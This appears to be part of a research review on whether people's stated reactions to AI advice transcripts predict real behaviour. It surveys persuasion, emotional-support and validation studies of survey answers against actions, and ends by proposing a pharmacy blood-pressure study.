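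### When live conversation has a larger effect

Live conversation can have larger effects than prepared text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people either chatted with an AI model about a British political issue or read a 200-word message from the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. With both models, the message moved opinion by about 7 percentage points and the conversation by about 10.

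The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so participants probably encountered more arguments than would fit in a 200-word message. They could also raise objections and get answers. The AI may have better arguments than the user on a political question, but a user who has quarreled with a sister knows facts about the quarrel that the AI lacks. This may be why live participants in the study of interpersonal conflicts were harder to persuade that they were wrong.

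People don't always prefer to interact. *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026) compared two chatbots with a static handbook in an experiment with 267 people. The handbook's readers felt more empowered than the chatbot users (a standardised difference of 0.40) and rated it more usable (80.47 compared with 74.22). In interviews, participants said they wanted an overview before specific guidance. A chatbot that gives advice one turn at a time doesn't provide that overview, and controlling the next question doesn't help much if the user doesn't yet know what to ask.

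Some studies have compared reading and conversation more carefully. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) gave students another group's views either through live dialogue with an AI or in a document based on the same source material. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared reading with live discussion for both human and AI partners, which tests whether interaction matters more with one than the other. It had only 50 people in each of the four conditions, enough to detect fairly large differences but not modest ones. Both studies compared a conversation with a text written for reading, so neither tested how people respond when they read the conversation itself.

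### Choosing whom to talk to

A transcript also usually leaves out whether the user wanted to talk to an AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The analysis covered 944 people in two experiments, one with GPT-4o and the other with Claude Opus 4.6.

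People who wanted the AI and got it gave the highest ratings. On seven-point scales, they rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher and their satisfaction 1.22 points higher than people who wanted the AI but got a human. Those who wanted a human but got the AI did not rate its empathy significantly higher than others rated their human partners' empathy, but they were about half a point more satisfied than the people who talked to a human. The "only" in the title is therefore slightly too strong.

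The AI's replies don't seem to explain why people who had chosen it liked it more. A language model coded the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether or not the person had chosen the AI, so an outsider reading them would have had little reason to rate the two sets differently. This limits what we can learn from results like those in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), where outside raters gave three language models' replies to Reddit posts average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for replies by people with a background in psychology. These scores are good evidence about the text, but they don't measure the disappointment of a user who had hoped for a person.

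Shi and colleagues could randomly assign people a partner, but not a preference for one. People who chose the AI already expected it to be less judgmental and to give better advice, so they may be people who enjoy talking to AI. Giving everyone else a choice might not make them like the AI more. The human partners were also strangers who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57, so a close friend would be a tougher comparison.

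Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger for a future emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Most of this gap seems to come from the human conversations, although the abstract describes it as AI increasing people's willingness to choose it again. According to the published group sizes, about 68% of the people assigned to the AI had chosen it beforehand, as had 62% of those assigned to a human. The share choosing AI therefore barely rose among people who talked to the AI, but fell by about 17 points among those who talked to a person.

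Participants who talked to a stranger found the stranger much less judgmental than expected, by 1.23 points, which may explain the fall. Those who talked to the AI found it about one point more supportive than expected. The question's wording changed slightly between the two occasions, and no group went without a conversation, so we can't say exactly how much each kind of partner changed people's minds.

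Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose a chatbot to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Participants could choose both. The change varied by assigned topic: interest in using a chatbot for personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned personal topics and went from 20.2% to 19.0% among those assigned impersonal ones.

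No one-off transcript study could have found this, because its participants don't have time to get used to a chatbot. But long studies lose people, and of the 2,539 who enrolled in this one, the analysis included only the 981 who kept up the daily conversations and completed the surveys. Before the study began, the people analysed in the personal group were already more willing than those in the impersonal group to discuss personal issues with a chatbot (31.6% against 20.2%). Random assignment alone would rarely produce a gap this large, so people who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have dropped out of the personal group more often. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but those who stayed may also have been easier to win over.

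## How well stated preferences predict behaviour

Even a live study can end with a stated preference, as Cheng and colleagues' did. Few studies check such answers against what people actually do, although many researchers want to draw conclusions about behaviour. *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) cites a review of 441 vignette experiments, 45% of which aimed to approximate real behaviour.

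### Level, effect and ranking

A survey can be right about one aspect of behaviour and wrong about another. Suppose readers of a transcript say whether they would book the check-up that a chatbot recommends, and a clinic counts how many users of the same chatbot book one:

| Version of the advice | Readers who say they would book | Users who book |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 10% |
| With an explanation | 70% | 18% |
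| With the hospital's name | 60% | 14% |

The survey is badly wrong about the share of people who show the behaviour. It also exaggerates the effect of an explanation, which adds 20 points among readers and 8 among users. But it ranks the two features correctly, since the explanation has twice the effect of the hospital's name in both columns.

A clinic deciding how many appointments to set aside needs to know how many people will act on the advice. A developer deciding whether explanations are worth writing needs to know how much they change behaviour. A developer who can add only one feature just needs to know how the options rank by effect.

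### Hypothetical bias and social desirability

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do in an imagined situation and what they do in a real one. Petzold and Wolbring (2019), in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, attribute it partly to missing information. Someone reading about a check-up may not think of the queue, the fee or the afternoon off work. People also fail to act on sincere intentions. Petzold and Wolbring cite a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.47 between intentions and behaviour, so intentions account for about 22% of the variation in behaviour.

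Social desirability is the tendency to give the answer that other people will approve of. A participant who usually ignores medical advice may not want to admit it to a researcher. With AI advice, it is harder to guess which answer people think others will approve of. Some may claim they would follow sensible advice, while others may claim they would never trust a chatbot without asking a doctor.

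A comparison between two versions of the advice can still be accurate despite either bias. If people exaggerate their willingness by the same amount in both, the difference between the versions stays the same. The comparison is less reliable if one version makes the respectable answer more obvious, or if nearly everyone says yes to both, leaving no room for a difference.

Petzold and Wolbring compared stated intentions with behaviour among 280 students in Mannheim. They sent half of the students an email that seemed to be meant for someone else. It told a man with a German or an Arabic name that he had won a scholarship and had a month to accept it. The other students saw a picture of the email and said how likely they would be to point out the mistake. Of these, 66.5% said they would definitely reply, but 37.9% of those who received the email did.

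In both groups, students were more helpful when the scholarship was worth €897 a month than when it was worth €100, and the name made no significant difference. Petzold and Wolbring conclude that surveys may reveal what influences behaviour even when their estimates of its level are wrong. But their experiment is small. Based on the published estimates, the margin of error for the name's effect on real replies is about 18 percentage points either way, so they could easily have missed serious discrimination. The scholarship's effect on real replies could be from 3 to 38 points. There is therefore little evidence on whether the scholarship's effect was the same size in both groups, although it had the same direction.

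### Citizenship votes in Switzerland

Until 2003, residents of some Swiss municipalities voted by secret ballot on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. They received a leaflet describing each applicant, including age, sex, origin, education and language skills. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto used these votes as a benchmark in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015). In 2014, they showed invented applicants to 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and compared how 21 details affected the survey answers with how the same details had affected the real votes.

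Country of origin had the strongest influence on the real votes. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Most other details had little effect.

Participants saw the applicants in one of five formats, and the researchers later tried one of the formats on students and staff at a university in Zurich. The errors in the table are differences from the real votes, in percentage points.

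| Format | Average error | Largest error | Participants who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two in a table, participant must pick one | 4 | 21 | – |
| The same, with the university sample | 7 | 28 | – |

Most of the real effects were close to zero, which makes an average error of 2 points less impressive. A survey that found no effects at all would have had an average error of at least 3 points, just from missing the penalties for four countries of origin. The best format reproduced the size of those penalties almost exactly, which is more impressive. The effects it estimated also ranked the real applicants fairly well. Its predicted rejection rates had a correlation of 0.75 with those predicted from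 the real votes, compared with 0.44 for the single paragraph.

Participants who read the single paragraph, the format most like the real leaflets, did not significantly penalise applicants of any origin. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that people who saw two applicants took the task more seriously, noting that these participants were less likely to accept everyone and spent about 60% longer on it.

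This evidence is weaker than it looks. Participants in the paired formats judged two applicants on each of ten screens, so they had twice as many chances to reject somebody. They took 60% longer but judged twice as many applicants, so they spent less time on each. The pairs may have worked by making differences in origin easier to notice, whether or not participants tried harder.

Even the best survey format, which correctly identified who faced discrimination, underestimated how often voters rejected applicants. It implied that they would reject about 21% of the real applicants, but the actual rejection rate was 37%.

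The university sample's answers predicted behaviour least well. The students did not penalise Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, although ordinary voters answering in the same format had penalised them heavily. A study of AI advice that recruits students could go wrong in the same way, even if the researchers write the transcripts carefully.

### Job applications in Germany

The Swiss voters and the survey participants were mostly different people, and their decisions were more than ten years apart. Forster and Neugebauer tried to match the people and the task more closely. In 2022 they sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to take part in a survey, without revealing that they had sent the earlier application. The 480 who completed it each judged eight applicants from a cover letter, a CV and a school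 certificate, then decided which ones to invite.

| | Swiss citizenship | German apprenticeships |
|---|---|---|
| Real decisions | Secret votes, up to 2003 | Replies to 3,002 applications |
| Survey | 1,979 citizens, 2014 | 480 of the same employers, eight weeks later |
| Level, real and survey | 37% and 21% rejected | 54% and 59% invited |
| Penalty for foreign origin, real | 15 to 19 points | 7 points |
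| Penalty for foreign origin, survey | About the same in the best format | 0.1 points |

In the German study, the survey came close to the real overall invitation rate but did not reproduce the effects of name and education. A Turkish name reduced the chance of a real invitation by 7.0 points but made practically no difference in the survey. Applicants who had dropped out of university did 2.8 points better in reality than those who had never gone, which was not statistically significant, but 5.0 points worse in the survey. For both name and education, the effect in the survey differed significantly from the real one.

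The survey may have shown no penalty for Turkish names because employers hid their bias. They knew that researchers would read their survey answers, but not that anyone was studying their replies to applications. Discrimination in hiring is also illegal, so admitting to it is riskier than admitting how one would vote. Forster and Neugebauer found no penalty even among employers who scored low on a questionnaire about presenting oneself favourably. However, the questionnaire asks about things like staying objective in arguments, and someone can answer it frankly while still hiding a dislike of Turkish applicants. Hidden bias therefore remains a plausible explanation for the name result, but it can't easily explain the education result, because employers can openly prefer one educational history to another.

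Carelessness does not explain either result well. Employers who spent longer on the survey, or said they took surveys seriously, gave answers no closer to the real effect of a Turkish name. The results for education support the same conclusion.

A mismatch between the tasks is also less likely than in most validation studies. The documents were nearly identical, both tasks ended in an invitation or a refusal, and the results didn't improve when the researchers kept only the 61% of employers who found the applicants typical. But some employers may have filled their vacancy during the eight weeks, in which case they could only invite an applicant hypothetically.

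The study can't rule out the influence of other applicants. Real applications competed with whatever others the employer received, while those in the survey competed with seven invented ones on the same page. An employer comparing a dropout with a similar applicant who had never started university may wonder why the dropout gave up, but might not think about this when reading the dropout's application among dozens of others.

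Forster and Neugebauer also checked whether seeing eight applicants had revealed the study's purpose to employers, by analysing only the first applicant each employer saw. In another check, they restricted the real applications to employers who later completed the survey. In both checks, the survey and the real applications still gave different results. But each check leaves only about 480 decisions on one side of the comparison, which gives a margin of error of roughly 9 points for the effect of a name. Either check could miss a true penalty of 7 points, so they don't rule out much on their own.

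Finally, inviting a real applicant takes an employer more time and effort than ticking a box in a survey. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that surveys may be better at predicting decisions that take little effort, but this is speculation because they didn't vary the effort required. The difference in effort should also have made employers much more generous in the survey, but they were only slightly more generous. Other studies give better evidence that effort matters.

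### When acting takes more effort than answering

Kmetty and Stefkovics compared people's answers with their later behaviour in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025). In 2022, Hungarian internet users rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to donate their social media data to various imaginary studies. Nine months later, the researchers invited 769 of them to take part in a real study. Participants had to download their data from Facebook and Google, upload it to a website and fill in a long questionnaire.

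Sixty-two percent of people consented to donate their data, but only 21% completed the upload. Of the rest who consented, 17% of the full sample never started the upload and 24% started but gave up. Among people who rated their willingness at 10, 34.7% donated, compared with 7.7% of those who rated it at 0. The correlation between willingness and donation was 0.28. Stated willingness therefore helped identify people who were more likely to donate, but most of those who gave a rating of 10 did not donate.

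The survey was also misleading about who would donate. Education didn't significantly predict willingness, yet the estimated donation rate was under 10% for people with the least education and over 30% for graduates. People who scored high on openness, a personality trait, were far more willing than others but no more likely to donate. Kmetty and Stefkovics suggest that education may partly measure the skill needed to download and upload the files, which a hypothetical donation doesn't require.

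These results concern differences between people. Kmetty and Stefkovics didn't test whether the features they varied in the imaginary studies, such as the payment, had the same effects on real donations. Asking about a situation close to the real one does seem to improve prediction a little. Answers about the studies offering the highest payment, which most resembled the real offer, accounted for 11% of the variation in how far people got, compared with 8% for the average of all their answers.

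The delay may have weakened the relationship, but stated willingness can exceed actual donation even without a delay. Kmetty and Stefkovics cite a study by Florian Keusch and colleagues that asked people for their Facebook data at the end of the same survey. About 80% were willing, but only about a third managed to donate.

*Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data* (Whiting and Ma, 2020) uses a survey of 1,897 rural residents in China to compare what people said they would do in an imaginary land dispute with what people who had experienced a dispute said they had done. Responses to the imaginary disputes overpredicted legal action, especially costly steps such as petitioning the government or going to court. The imaginary and real disputes also gave significantly different results on whether political connections and legal knowledge made people more likely to act.

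The people with real disputes weren't a random group, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected their response. Their behaviour was also self-reported. Still, the largest errors were for the most demanding actions, as we would expect if people in imaginary disputes overlook or underestimate obstacles.

Much of the advice that chatbots give is hard to carry out. Someone can quickly agree with a good argument for leaving a job, seeing a doctor or apologising to a brother, but acting on it is harder. Transcript studies are probably most misleading about how often people would act on advice of this kind, even if readers answer honestly.

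### Higher trust and the same donations

The experiment by Maier and colleagues is the clearest example of people rating advisers differently without a detectable difference in behaviour. People deciding how to split a lottery prize with a charity rated the AI (ChatGPT-5.5) far above human advisers on trustworthiness, rationality and quality of advice, with standardised differences of about 0.9. But donations didn't differ significantly between people who had talked to the AI, a person or nobody.

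The experiment was a poor test of whether trust in an adviser affects behaviour, so it is weak evidence that trust has no effect. When advisers named a sum for the charity, the humans suggested £35.90 on average, only 80p less than the AI. Someone who completely trusted the AI would therefore have donated almost the same amount as someone who completely trusted a human. To test this better, researchers could have each kind of adviser recommend £20 to a random half of participants and £60 to the rest. If people trust the AI more and act on that trust, the difference in donations between the two recommendations should be larger when they come from the AI.

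Many participants also had little reason to change their minds. Those who received advice first stated a provisional donation, which accounted for about 69% of the variation in their final donations, according to a calculation from the published statistics. An automated analysis of the conversations found that 87% of the AI advisers endorsed what the participant was doing or planning, compared with 47% of the human advisers. People may have liked the AI's advice partly because following it required so little change.

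Modest effects remain possible. The 95% interval for the difference between the two kinds of adviser runs from about £8 less donated with the AI to £3 more. Talking to the AI could have lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice. Maier and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 5.2 in favour of no difference between the advisers, meaning their data are 5.2 times as likely if there is no difference as under the alternative they specified. The Bayes factor for no difference between AI advice and no advice is only 2.4, which is weak evidence.

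Only 64% of the people advised by humans believed they were talking to a human, but limiting the analysis to those people left the main results unchanged. The money was real, but participants received it only if they won the lottery, so they may have been more generous than they would be with £97 they already had.

Other studies also found that preferences between advisers are a poor guide to how people use advice. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports that people's preference for one source didn't predict whether or how they used its forecasts. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), many participants preferred an AI whose input data had been selected jointly by an algorithm and a human expert, but they relied on its advice no more than on advice from AIs whose inputs had been selected by only one of the two.

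People can also follow advice partially, which a yes-or-no question conceals. A common measure is the weight of advice,

(final choice − first choice)/(advice − first choice).

If someone plans to put 40% of their pension into shares, a chatbot recommends 80%, and they settle on 60%, the weight they gave the advice is (60 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.5. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions could revise an imaginary portfolio after an AI recommended changes. Those who did typically made about half of the recommended adjustment, along with other changes that the AI hadn't suggested. They could reasonably answer either yes or no if asked whether they followed the advice, so the study recorded their stated preferences in more detail than that question would. It did not measure behaviour, because nobody moved real pension money.

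### Reports of following advice

Luettgau and colleagues asked about real decisions but had to rely on self-reports. They randomly assigned participants either to one of eight versions of a conversation with GPT-4o about a personal problem or to a control group that discussed hobbies and interests. About 95% returned for the follow-up survey, in which 75.6% of participants in the advice groups and 59.5% of those in the control group reported following the chatbot's advice.

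The control group had a friendly chat with the same AI, so comparing the groups shows the effect of discussing a personal problem, but not how many people acted because of the advice. Someone who already planned to see a doctor could truthfully report following the chatbot's advice to see one. Measuring the chatbot's influence would require a group with similar problems who received no advice, and a question that everyone could answer, such as whether they had seen a doctor.

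It's also hard to tell how much of the advice people followed. If a chatbot makes five suggestions and users have an independent 25% chance of acting on each, about 76% of them will act on at least one. The chatbot made more suggestions per conversation about personal problems than about hobbies, which may explain part of the 16-point difference between the groups.

Participants who said after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. This association may overstate how well stated intentions predict behaviour, because each participant gave both answers and may have wanted to appear consistent or helpful. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that social desirability and faulty memory could have affected the reports.

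The comparison between the eight versions is more convincing, because participants in every version discussed personal problems. Giving the chatbot access to a participant's background and earlier answers raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. If people exaggerated about equally with and without this feature, the 4-point difference is a fair estimate of its effect, even though both percentages are too high.

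The researchers detected no lasting benefit to well-being from the advice. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed personal problems felt slightly worse than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported better well-being than those who hadn't, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may have lives that were already improving, or may tend to give cheerful answers in surveys.

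Reported advice-following stayed above 60% even when the problem was serious or the suggested action was demanding. People may take risky advice from chatbots as readily as trivial advice, or they may exaggerate how often they follow advice more when the matter is important, as the Chinese land study would lead us to expect. Appointment records, job applications or messages to the estranged brother would help to show which explanation is right, but few participants would agree to share all of these.

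### The missing study

No study appears to have shown people a transcript of AI advice and then recorded whether the same people followed such advice in real life. The closest studies each lack an important part of this design. Park and colleagues had the same people read advice and then choose advisers for new tasks, but the tasks were imaginary. In one experiment on source labels for medical advice, readers could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. Saving a link is real behaviour, but it takes one click and doesn't involve following the advice. Maier and colleagues recorded a decision with money at stake, but participants didn't read a transcript first.

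Petzold and Wolbring argue that a good validation study keeps the people, the situation and the varied features as similar as possible, and changes only whether it measures an intention or an action. For AI advice, going to a pharmacy for a free blood pressure check would be a suitable action to measure. It is safe, useful and slightly inconvenient, and the pharmacy would have a record of who came.

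Researchers could recruit adults who haven't had a blood pressure check for a year and ask for permission to see their pharmacy records. Participants would read a transcript in which a chatbot advises someone like them to have a check. For a random half, the transcript would also explain why high blood pressure matters. Everyone would then say whether they would go. Two months later, a working chatbot in the pharmacy's app would give them the same advice. The researchers would again randomise who got the explanation, so that its effect on attendance didn't depend on which transcript people had read.

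Comparing the stated and actual attendance rates would show how far the survey's estimate of attendance was off. Comparing the explanation's effect in each part would show whether the survey predicted that effect correctly. Varying a second feature, such as whether the chatbot carries the pharmacy's name, would also test whether the survey ranked the two features' effects correctly. Another group should use the app without reading a transcript first, because people who have said they would go may feel obliged to do so.

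The study would need roughly 5,100 people to complete both parts, assuming that about half of readers say they would go and about a fifth of users do. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting that an explanation's effect on attendance is 5 percentage points smaller than its effect on stated intentions. A study of 500 could show that most people who say yes don't turn up, but it couldn't reliably distinguish an accurate survey estimate of the explanation's effect from one that is twice the true size.

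The researchers should also ask everyone afterwards whether they had the check, and compare the answers with the pharmacy's records. If 40% say they had it but the pharmacy recorded only 20%, we would have good reason to doubt that all of the 75.6% who reported following GPT-4o's advice did so.
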